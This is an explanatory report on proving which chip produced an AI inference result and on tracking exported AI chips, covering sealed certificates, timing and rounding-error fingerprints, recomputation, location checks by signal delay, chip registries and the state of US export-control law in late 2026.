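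Occasional visits alone are not enough, because the attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer's post, and the host can remove the equipment afterwards. Inspectors also need either a tamper-evident case or cameras that they control.

The inspector must also deal with keys the host may have stolen before the first visit. A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new platform instance ID, so forged reports under the old identity would no longer match the verifier's records. The inspector could watch the reset, record the new ID and close the case, then check the case on every later visit. If the case is damaged, the verifier should distrust every certificate issued since the last inspection that found it intact. With visits every three months, the ministry could lose up to three months of certificates, and it would find out only after relying on them.

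## Can anything show that the chip was actually used?

If an inspector has sealed the case in Oslo and the "at most" claim holds, the ministry knows that no other machine contributed to its summary, but the H100 could still have been idle. To prove that the H100 was used, the host needs evidence from the computation itself. This could be a record kept by hardware or software that the ministry trusts, or behaviour that is hard to imitate on other hardware, such as speed or a pattern of rounding errors.

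Evidence about a host's chip can show its type, which individual chip it is, whether it is attached to the machine, whether it is busy, or whether it computed a particular output. Only the last supports the claim that the chip was actually used, and most methods show something weaker.

### Publishing the inference code

If the ministry can read the host's inference program, it can check where the summary comes from. The program must send the document to the GPU, build the summary only from the tokens the GPU returns, and hash that summary for the certificate. It must not fall back on the CPU when the GPU is missing, and it must not store old summaries. If the enclave's measurement matches this code, and the driver's encrypted session connects to the attested H100, then the summary came from the H100.

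Even with honest code, the H100 may not do all the work for a request. Busy servers often save the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins the same way, and another chip may have computed those results a day earlier. The ministry could require the host to turn off this caching for certified requests.

The host can publish its code and still keep its model secret, because the program can load private weights and put their hash in the certificate. Publishing would reveal very little if the host runs open-source serving software, but a host that has written its own faster software would have to reveal its code, which Noema's scheme lets it hide. The host could show the code to an independent reviewer instead, but then the ministry has to trust the reviewer.

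### Certificates signed by the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI chips sign certificates describing how they produced their results. These workload certificates could confirm that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input, which is the actual-use claim. A limited open-source version already exists. In the full version, the chip would start only software that always issues certificates, so the host could not delete an unfavorable certificate or avoid creating it.

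The trusted software has to work out what the chip is doing, which is difficult if the host wants to mislead it. The software can inspect the GPU's programs and memory, but 16 gigabytes of numbers could be a model's weights or a scrambled table of stored answers. Baker and colleagues say it is an open problem how to verify the code and find the model and data in memory when the host may have disguised them.

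The host could declare where everything is, so that the trusted software only has to check the declaration. This would expose the code and weights to software on the host's own machine, but the ministry would receive only hashes. Many companies would probably find that easier to accept than publishing the code and weights. However, the trusted software would still have to analyze the code well enough to distinguish a real model from a lookup table.

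The chip's security also has to hold up against attacks by its owner. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough, and a flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. They estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their working paper covers agreements between states about clusters of thousands of chips, where spending on that scale is at least conceivable, but a ministry that wants a certified summary cannot wait for new chips.

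### Counting operations

A meter on the chip would reveal much less about the host's software. Reading the ministry's 10,000-token report and writing a 500-token summary with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the H100 signed a count of its operations when the seal closed and another when it opened, the ministry could compare the difference with this estimate instead of relying on a ceiling hundreds of times higher.

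The host would disclose only a number, but it could be used to work out the model's size. Dividing 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations by two operations per parameter per token, and then by 10,500 tokens, gives about 8 billion parameters. A company that keeps its model's size secret might object.

The H100 has no such meter. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the chip has no sealed log and that a host with full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Even a perfect meter would show only that the chip was busy. The workload could multiply random numbers on the H100 for a few seconds while the processor returned a stored summary.

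Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the monitoring to the extra processor that Aarne and Petrie propose. Baker and colleagues describe FlexHEG devices as a kind of network tap that intercepts the data chips exchange and compares it with the workload the host reports. A separate device can be simpler than an AI chip and can come from a supplier that both sides trust. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chip.

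A device on the H100's connection to the rest of the machine could record that the ministry's document went in and the summary came out. That links the chip to the output much more closely than a count of operations does. But the machine's processor could write the summary itself, scramble it, and send it to the GPU, which would unscramble it and send it back. To rule this out, someone has to recompute the summary or inspect the GPU's program. In protected mode the H100 also encrypts this traffic, so the device would need the keys to read it. Research on these devices is at an early stage, and one funder granted $4.1 million for it in 2024.

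### Recording which programs the GPU runs

To run a model, the processor launches a long series of small programs on the GPU. Each launch names a program and sets the number of threads that will run it. WarpGuard, a system that researchers at Nvidia and two British universities built, records these launches and checks them. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, describe three records that it sends to a verifier:

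- the path that the application takes through its own code on the processor
- each GPU launch, with a hash of the program, the number of threads and the line of code that requested it
- the path that the GPU takes through each program

Recording thousands of GPU threads separately would take far too much memory. But Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard makes one entry per group. The verifier compares the entries with a map of permitted paths, prepared in advance from a trusted copy of the software.

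The researchers tested this by reproducing a known attack in which bad input makes a GPU program jump to a function it should never call. The verifier detected the jump. SAGE would have missed it because it checks the program only before the program starts.

The researchers tested WarpGuard with eight image-processing models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board for robots and similar devices. WarpGuard slowed the models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9 when it recorded only calls between functions, and by 15.5 to 120 when it recorded every branch. Most of the slowdown came from the tools that insert the recording code. CPUs have built-in tracing that adds less than 5% overhead, but Nvidia offers no public equivalent for its GPUs. The researchers left automatic checking for later, so a person still has to compare the recorded launches with the permitted ones.

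WarpGuard protects an honest owner against an attacker who exploits a bug in the owner's application, but in Oslo the owner is the suspect. WarpGuard keeps its GPU records in memory that the monitored program can also write to, so the owner could write a GPU program that alters them. It also identifies GPU programs by FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that isn't meant to resist deliberate forgery. Switching to a better hash would be easy, but protecting the records probably requires new hardware.

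The host would also have to disclose to the verifier a map of every GPU program and a list of the launches that each part of the application may make. This is less than the source code, but a competitor could learn much from it. The ministry could settle for the list of launches alone, which would show that the H100 had run, say, a standard Nvidia program for multiplying matrices several thousand times during the session. The list would not include the numbers in those matrices, so the workload could have multiplied random ones.

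### Keeping the document away from the processor

The at-most claim turns into an actual-use claim if the list of hardware has only one entry. In Oslo the seal contains an H100 and a processor, and either could have written the summary. Suppose the sealing program decrypted the document directly into the GPU's memory, and kept the workload's processor code from reading that memory until the summary was final. Then only the H100 could have worked on the document. The summary clearly describes the document, so something must have worked on it, and the H100 is all that remains. (The sealing program runs on the processor too, but its code is public.)

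The host would not have to reveal any code, but it would have to rebuild its server. Normally the processor splits the text into tokens before the GPU receives it, and reads each new token to decide whether the answer is finished. The sealing program or the GPU would have to take over both tasks. The sealing program would also have to control all copying out of the GPU's memory, which Noema's protocol does not do.

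The barrier would also have gaps, because a GPU program could leak parts of the document to the processor by varying how long it runs. Even a perfect barrier would prove only that the H100 did some work on the document, and that work might just be looking up a stored answer.

### Puzzles that keep a GPU busy

All of these records depend on trusted software or hardware. Monfared and colleagues instead asked what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the host nor the GPU. They built four probes, each of which sends the GPU a task and times the reply:

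- The hash search asks for an input whose hash falls below a target. The GPU has to try many inputs, and each try uses a lot of memory.
- The squaring chain asks for a long series of squarings in which each step needs the previous result, so extra cores can't shorten it. The GPU runs many chains at once.
- The matrix puzzle asks for multiplications of large matrices, which use the same circuits as most of a language model's arithmetic.
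- The memory challenge fills the GPU's memory with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a hash that depends on that data.

The researchers ran the first three tasks while language models of different sizes used the same GPU. The table shows the average time to solve each task.

| Probe | GPU | No model running | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
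| Hash search | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | Not reported |
| Squaring chain | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s | 6.0 s with Llama 2 (12 GB) |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s with Qwen2.5-72B (48 GB) |

A running model slowed every probe, but the delay does not reliably indicate the model's size. Llama 2 slowed the squaring chain less than TinyLlama did, though it used six times as much memory. The researchers attribute this to differences in which of the GPU's circuits each model uses most.

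The time the hash search takes also depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, so an idle T4 that averages 19 seconds takes more than 30 seconds about 21% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B running, it takes that long about 56% of the time. A single slow reply is therefore weak evidence that the chip is busy, and the verifier has to average many replies.

For the memory challenge, the researchers put 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the machine's ordinary memory instead of the GPU's. That gap is large compared with the delay in their remote test, which was 25 milliseconds and varied by about one. Running the 48-gigabyte model at the same time was detectable because the model and the data did not both fit into the GPU's 96 gigabytes, which slowed the replies.

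These probes suit an inspector who suspects a host of using a GPU for something it has not declared. The host can't easily reply faster than the hardware allows, so a quick reply is good evidence that the GPU is free. The ministry's host wants to prove the opposite, that the GPU was busy. A slow reply is no evidence of that, since any host can wait a few seconds before replying. A quick reply shows that a fast chip spent that time on the puzzle instead of the summary.

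The memory challenge has the same limitation. A quick reply shows that 60 gigabytes of the GPU's memory held random data rather than a model. Monfared and colleagues present the probes as indicators of use, "not as proofs", and they did not measure how often someone relying on the probes would wrongly accuse or clear a host.

### Rounding errors in the output

A computer rounds after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Take 100.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 and round to a whole number after each addition. Adding from the left gives 101 and then 102, while adding the two small numbers first gives 1 and then 101. Different GPUs order and round their additions differently, and this shows in a model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token.

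Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used these differences to identify the type of GPU running a model. They prompted a known model for random words, took the highest logits for each token, and split each logit into its sign, exponent and fraction. A classifier then learned which patterns belonged to which platform. In their hardest test, it chose among 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three software versions. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. When they spread a 70-billion-parameter model over several GPUs, the classifier distinguished H100s, L40s, A40s and AMD's MI300X in two number formats with 97.3% accuracy.

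The method depends on knowing the model. When the researchers trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, it identified the number format only 23% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The batch size also changes the logits, so the verifier needs separate training data for each common size. Some GPUs are too similar to tell apart. In tests on image models, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti gave the same results.

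All H100s that run the same software should make the same rounding errors, so this evidence can't identify an individual chip. It also can't show where the chip is, because the host could forward the question to an H100 in another country. Monfared and colleagues use a similar fingerprint and accept that it allows outsourcing to an identical GPU.

Rounding errors are more useful inside a seal, where fewer chips could have done the work. If the only candidates are an H100 and an Intel processor, and the logits behind the summary have the H100's rounding pattern, the H100 probably did the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues compared only accelerators, but the differences between an accelerator and a server processor should be at least as large. The Intel processor could imitate the H100's rounding by copying the order of its operations, but this would make it even slower. The test would also require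 the host to hand over logits, which reveal more about a secret model than the text does.

### Telling individual chips apart

An H100's key already identifies it, but many GPUs have no key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a physical fingerprint for these. A GPU has many small processing units at different distances from its memory. A program measures how long each unit takes to reach different parts of the memory, and the resulting map of delays is the fingerprint. Any customer who can run a program on the GPU can make one.

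The map is stable. The researchers ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and made a map about once a minute. The delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, and every map was almost identical to the first.

A fingerprint must also be unique to one chip, and the evidence for that is much thinner than the evidence for stability. The paper reports that a classifier separated two chips with 100% accuracy, but they were different models. The RTX 5090 has 170 processing units and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting units. The researchers removed differences in average speed before running the classifier, which shows that the shapes of the maps differ too. They did not test two chips of the same model, and cite earlier work for that case. A ministry that wants to tell one H100 from another would need a test on many H100s.

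The method looks better at identifying a chip's type. The researchers measured five GPUs in all and compared the memory layouts of three data-centre chips. The older V100 showed a single block of memory. The H200's processing units split into two groups of 66, and the B200's into two groups of 74. In both newer chips, a unit took about 30 cycles longer to reach the other group's memory.

Unlike a key, a delay map is not secret. A host that has measured a chip once could return the stored map later if it can alter the measuring program or its results. Even a genuine map shows only that the chip was present when the program ran, not that it produced the summary, because the measurement is a separate computation.

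### Network taps and recomputation

The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* comes closest to a general method for proving that a chip was actually used without requiring new chips. It combines network taps with recomputation of randomly chosen records. Random checks can catch rare cheating. If the host falsifies 1% of its answers and the evaluators recompute 300, their chance of picking at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But recomputation shows only whether an answer is right for the declared model, not which chip produced it, so a correct answer from another server would pass. The working paper therefore adds air-gapping and physical monitoring to keep other servers from contributing.

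A tap's position determines how precisely it can locate the work. When a model runs on four servers, they exchange intermediate numbers throughout the computation, and a tap between them can record which server sent what. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, so a tap at the edge of that machine would record only the request and the answer. The evaluators could not tell whether the H100 or the processor beside it did the work. To find out, they would need a tap on the GPU's own connection.

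Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of the taps' data as open problems. A dishonest host might also design code and data that reproduce the right results when rerun, even though the host did not do the computation as declared. Researchers still need tests to detect this.

Recomputation requires access to the model, the code and the sampled customers' prompts. To limit the exposure, Baker and colleagues suggest a small trusted cluster that the two sides guard jointly. The verifier supplies and secures the chips, and the host controls what information leaves the building. The verifier might learn only whether the check passed. The host still has to load its model onto chips supplied by the verifier, which is very different from Noema's offer to leave its code alone.

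### What each kind of evidence shows

The table assumes that the trusted parts of each method work as intended.

| Evidence | Type of chip | Individual chip | Present | Busy | Computed this output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published inference code, bound to an attested GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workload certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the software can identify the model and data |
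| Signed operation counter | Yes | Yes | Only if bound to the enclave | Yes | No |
| FlexHEG device beside the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with recomputation or inspection of the code |
| Record of GPU programs | No | No | Yes, for some GPU | Yes | No |
| Document hidden from the processor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps with very little work |
| Timed puzzles | Minimum speed only | No | Only inside a seal | Only with the puzzle | No |
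| Memory challenge | Memory size and speed only | No | Only inside a seal | No | No |
| Rounding errors | Yes, for a known model | No | No | No | Shows only the type of chip |
| Map of memory delays | Yes | Untested for chips of the same model | Yes, if the host cannot forge the map | No | No |
| Network taps with recomputation | No | Only with a tap around that chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, for sampled work inside the tap |

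Most of the methods that reach the last column require the host to disclose its code, load its model onto a trusted cluster or install new hardware. If the host refuses all of these, the ministry can try to combine weaker evidence.

### A seal, a recomputation and a deadline

Suppose the ministry's summary comes from a sealed session, matches what the declared model would write, and is ready within a few seconds. The seal rules out machines elsewhere, which leaves the H100 and the processor. The match rules out a model that needs less computation. If the processor is too slow to run the declared model in that time, the H100 must have done most of the computation.

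This example uses the same 10,000-token report, 500-token summary and 8-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the processor performs 50 trillion operations per second and reads its memory at 300 gigabytes per second. The table shows the minimum time for several ways to produce the summary. In two of them, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the declared model checks them, which does not change the result. The figures exclude drafting time.

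| Method | Reading the report | Writing the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one token at a time | 0.2 s | 2.4 s | 2.6 s |
| Processor, one token at a time | 3.2 s | 26.7 s | 29.9 s |
| Processor, with four tokens accepted per pass | 3.2 s | 6.7 s | 9.9 s |
| Processor, with eight tokens accepted per pass | 3.2 s | 3.3 s | 6.5 s |

A real H100 runs below its peak rates, so suppose an honest host needs four seconds and the ministry sets a five-second deadline. The processor misses that deadline in every row. Without drafts, it could have done less than a fifth of the writing in five seconds.

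The sample certificate's eight-second deadline would be too long, because a processor with good drafts could finish in 6.5 seconds. A second processor would roughly halve the times in the table, and faster software could reduce them further. The verifier should therefore test an identical machine without its GPU, using the fastest software it can find, and set the deadline below the time that machine takes, with some margin.

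The match with the declared model is as important as the deadline, because a model with 1 billion parameters could read the report and write a summary on the processor in about 3.7 seconds. The ministry can detect the substitution if it has the declared model. It can run the report and the finished summary through the model in a single pass and check whether each token was the one the model ranked highest, without writing the summary again. At peak rates, this takes an H100 less than 0.2 seconds.

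The ministry has to allow for small differences, since batch size and hardware can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. If the model is secret, someone else has to run the check on a trusted cluster. So with the combination, the host can keep its inference code private but has to make its model available for testing.

A stored answer still defeats all three checks. If the report was already public, the right model could have summarized it abroad in advance. That summary would match the recomputation and meet the deadline without using the H100. Last month's summary could also serve as a draft. If the processor has to correct it in 20 places, it needs about 21 passes and finishes in roughly 4.3 seconds.

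The ministry can make stored answers much less useful by including a secret random number with its encrypted document. Models often choose each token at random from the likely candidates, and the ministry could require the host to use the number to make those choices, following a published rule. A summary saved earlier would reflect different choices and fail the recomputation. The number must be encrypted too, because if it were sent openly, like the nonce, the host could send it abroad with the public report before the seal closed.

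This does not help much with short answers. If a model rates a shipment "high risk" with 99% probability, almost any random number produces the same rating, so a stored answer will nearly always match. A small model on the processor may also give the same rating as the large one. The host could support a short answer by committing to a fingerprint of the intermediate numbers, as in TOPLOC, because a small model cannot produce the large model's fingerprint. But for a public report, the host could also have saved the fingerprint beforehand.

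If the seal contains eight H100s, meeting the deadline shows that at least one of them worked on the summary, but not which one. To identify the chip, the host has to seal only one GPU, and the "at most" claim has to hold for that GPU.

Batching weakens the evidence for each customer. Suppose 32 customers send similar requests and share a ten-second session. The processor could answer one request in 6.5 seconds with good drafts while the H100 answered the other 31, and no customer could rule out that theirs was the one the processor answered. An auditor who can check the whole batch can conclude that the H100 answered at least 29 of the requests, but not which ones. The 32 requests need about 5.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the processor can perform 5 × 10¹⁴ in ten seconds, enough for about three requests.

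## What does the binding add to tracking chips?

An export-control officer needs to know less than the ministry does. If an American company sells 1,000 GPUs to a cloud company in Malaysia, the officer wants to know whether all 1,000 are still there a year later. The officer doesn't need to know whether they were busy or idle, so the gap between the "at most" claim and actual use matters much less.

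FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports chip tracking, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. The group argues that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, cannot keep up with smuggling on this scale.

### A registry of keys

A chip registry would list each chip's entity ID, the public half of its device identity key, its owner, its site and the date of its last successful check. To check a chip, the registry would send it a nonce and verify the signed reply against the certificate on file. The registry would also provide a record of which ID to expect, which the ministry lacked in its own test.

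*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how to start tracking chips. Officials first locate each chip, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories. They then watch the chips with cameras or with checks built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because such sites may be hard to find and partly because few companies make the chips.

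A signed reply is harder to fake than a row of servers. *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (Exame, 2026) describes a case in which US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors while sending about $510 million of real equipment to China within a few weeks. The article reports no verdict. Even if a replica fooled an inspector who was counting servers, it could not sign a reply to the registry.

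The owner's name is harder to keep up to date because a signature identifies the chip, not its buyer, so the registry would depend on every seller to report every sale. After Bloomberg reported Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Sales records can identify the first buyer, but in this case only after someone had found the servers.

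### What exists today

No government appears to run a registry of chip keys. The closest existing system is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The operator installs an open-source program on each server, and the program sends data on power, temperature, use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the program is read-only. Once a day, or on demand, the program also collects signed evidence from each GPU, and Nvidia's attestation service checks that evidence.

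Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H100 outside Oslo but cannot attest it. It offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, even though the H100 has a key and other Nvidia software can check it.

The service was optional when Nvidia introduced it in December 2025. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a weak defence against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia now required new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, which are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

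Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the total, since Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs assumed four million H100s alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no timetable for the new requirement and did not say exactly how it would verify locations. Nvidia also has not disclosed a penalty for refusing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, so an official could not yet use the system to look up any given chip.

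| Measure | What success would show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection after delivery | The right number of machines are on site | Nvidia does this at customer sites |
| Signed evidence from the GPU | A genuine GPU with known firmware replied | Available in Fleet Intelligence for Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Estimate of location from signal delay | The chip is probably in a certain country | Nvidia has developed it but has not published the details |
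| Timed reply signed by the GPU itself | The key is within a certain distance | Proposed |
| Government registry of keys, owners and sites | Every listed chip has an owner and a recent check | Proposed |
| Sealed inference certificate | A registered chip was available to a sealed workload | Proposed and untested |

### How far away can the chip be?

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server sends a nonce to a chip and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is at most 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres away.

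A verifier that doesn't trust the host's network should allow for a faster radio link and use 1,500 kilometres.

How much a reply time reveals about a chip's location depends on which countries are nearby. A 10-millisecond reply to Oslo would not even show that the H100 was outside Russia, because the Russian city of Kaliningrad is within 1,000 kilometres, as are Stockholm and Berlin. The same reply to Singapore would rule out both the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and the Chinese mainland, which is farther, even over a radio link.

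A host can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could come from anywhere, because a host in Kuala Lumpur can delay replies until its chip appears to be as far away as Shanghai, and a congested network can also slow replies from a nearby chip.

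Signing time also loosens the bound. If signing takes 40 milliseconds, a server that times the whole exchange has to add 4,000 kilometres to the bound, unless it knows the chip cannot sign any faster and can subtract the delay.

Nvidia's software estimates a GPU's location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes the result as about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That could be accurate enough to show that an honest customer's equipment is in the wrong country, but a dishonest customer would be harder to catch. If the program on the server sent the timed reply and the GPU provided its signature separately, a host could leave one server in Malaysia to answer the timed messages and forward the signature requests to GPUs in Shanghai. To prevent this, the GPU would have to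 sign the timed reply itself.

Even then, the test locates whatever device holds the key. For Scher and Thiergart, the main security problem with remote location checks is protecting the key. A smuggler who extracted it could put a copy in a small computer in Kuala Lumpur and ship the GPU to Shanghai. The registry would receive prompt, valid replies from Malaysia for years. The registry might notice if the GPU in Shanghai also replied, but the smuggler would have no reason to let it do so.

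### What a certificate adds

A plain challenge shows that a registered chip is switched on and reachable. An inference certificate also identifies the machine the chip is attached to, the trusted software on that machine, and an output the chip may have helped produce. For the H100 outside Oslo, the registry would learn that the chip answered at 09:14 from inside an enclave on a known server. If the chip later moved to another server, the next certificate would show a different processor.

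Ordinary business also produces certificates, so a host that answers 1,000 sealed requests a day provides 1,000 sightings of its chips without any extra checks. But an officer worried about smuggling gains little from more than one sighting a day, and a daily challenge burdens the host much less than sealing its workloads.

A certificate may be weaker evidence of location than a direct challenge to the GPU. The sealing program's statement about location depends on the processor's key, which is probably easier to steal than the GPU's. A direct challenge avoids that dependence because the GPU signs the timed reply with its own key. The registry should therefore challenge the GPU directly, even if it also receives certificates.

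If the "at most" claim holds and every chip on the certificate's list is registered, no smuggled GPU helped answer that request. A registry alone cannot show this. A bank could use such certificates to check that its certified requests had not gone to smuggled hardware. But the usual customers for smuggled chips will not ask for certificates, so the certificates protect careful buyers more than they hinder smugglers.

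Neither the registry nor the certificate identifies the customer. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and every check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Controlling this kind of access requires records of who rents the chips, which come from the host's accounts rather than its hardware.

### What does silence mean?

The new owner of a smuggled chip can stop it from sending certificates by removing the monitoring program or keeping the machine off the internet. The registry would also receive no certificates from a GPU that had failed, was waiting for repair, or was switched off to save electricity, so missing certificates do not prove that a chip was smuggled.

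Suppose a host has 10,000 registered GPUs, and about 200 of them are silent on a normal day for innocent reasons. If the host secretly sells 100 others into China, the registry will show about 300 silent chips but not which 100 were sold.

Waiting narrows the search. If half of the remaining innocent chips return each week, only about 12 of the original 200 will still be silent after four weeks, along with all 100 smuggled ones. The registry would then have a short list of chips, each with a last known owner and a site that an inspector could visit. But the alleged smugglers needed about four weeks to move their $510 million of equipment, so the list would help more to catch the seller than to recover the chips.

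The host could then claim that the missing GPUs had broken. A dead GPU can't sign, so cryptography can't distinguish it from a replica, and a serial number on a label is easy to copy. The registry would need another rule, such as requiring owners to return dead boards to Nvidia or destroy them in front of a witness.

People can also explain why a chip has stopped reporting when the tracking system can't. An employee who saw the servers leave, for example, could disclose a move that the registry doesn't show. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. The bill had passed the Senate but still needed a vote in the House. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective.

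### The law in December 2026

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. An early version from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June, is looser. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some reliable way to verify whether an exported chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the department names.

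Several methods would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or from another company that the department considers reliable
- timed messages between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that the department finds convincing

A company could therefore comply even if none of its chips signed anything. The department could also start a registry by recording each chip's location and current user, but the text does not require it to. The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a check fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, so the drafters evidently expected some chips to stop responding for innocent reasons.

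The text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It doesn't cover ordinary processors or network switches, so a record under this law could include the H100 outside Oslo but not the Intel processor beside it, whose key the certificates depend on. The duty would apply when somebody exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so a chip already in Norway might not be covered until its next transfer.

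The act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with new limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to her sources, these measures had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

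In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could track its chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its own requirement for neoclouds. Rough location checks on cooperative customers now look feasible, but no one has publicly tested whether they would catch an owner who is trying to cheat.

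A separate Commerce Department rule already deals with renting. According to a Reuters report quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the department announced in November 2026 that overseas data centres serving Chinese AI companies had 90 days to obtain licences. It also imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk of illegal shipments through those countries. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

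### Would certificates expose a host's fleet?

A competitor could estimate how many GPUs a host owns by buying sealed answers from it. If the competitor buys 200 answers, their certificates form 19,900 pairs. If the host assigns requests to its GPUs at random, and the two certificates name the same GPU in ten of those pairs, the host has roughly 19,900 ÷ 10 = 1,990 GPUs.

The registry could prevent this by supplying pseudonyms for the certificates and keeping the list that links them to real chips. Each certificate would need a new pseudonym, because a competitor could still count chips if each chip kept the same pseudonym for a given customer. The disadvantage is that customers would have to ask the registry whether the same chip had answered twice.

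Pseudonyms don't hide anything from the registry, which has to recognise each chip to track it. The host's protection here has to come from limits on what the registry collects and passes on. For example, the registry could tell an officer looking for smuggled chips only that all 1,000 GPUs had replied from the permitted region. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in remote checks because they might reveal only a chip's general location, and a bound of 1,000 kilometres doesn't reveal an address.

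*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that careless designs could help governments expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. This objection applies more strongly to certificates than to a registry, which records where chips are. A certificate links a chip to the time and hash of a particular output, so anyone who also had the customer's files could work out who had used which machine and when. Officials don't need this information to track chips, so hosts should send certificates to their customers and only plain signed replies to the registry. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also collects more than tracking requires, such as how busy a GPU is.

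In August 2025, Nvidia warned that backdoors and kill switches would be a "gift" to hackers, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). This is a good argument against remote control but a much weaker one against location checks, because a chip that signs a nonce does not accept commands from the registry.

### Would other countries accept an American registry?

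China objected to chip tracking before Congress had voted on it. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to China Daily (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and positioning" functions and said that US experts had described this technology and remote shutdown as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In December, in the post that introduced its monitoring software, it added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. That statement is compatible with the software, which can measure signal delays from a server without any tracking device in the chip, but it is unlikely to reassure a government that fears tracking.

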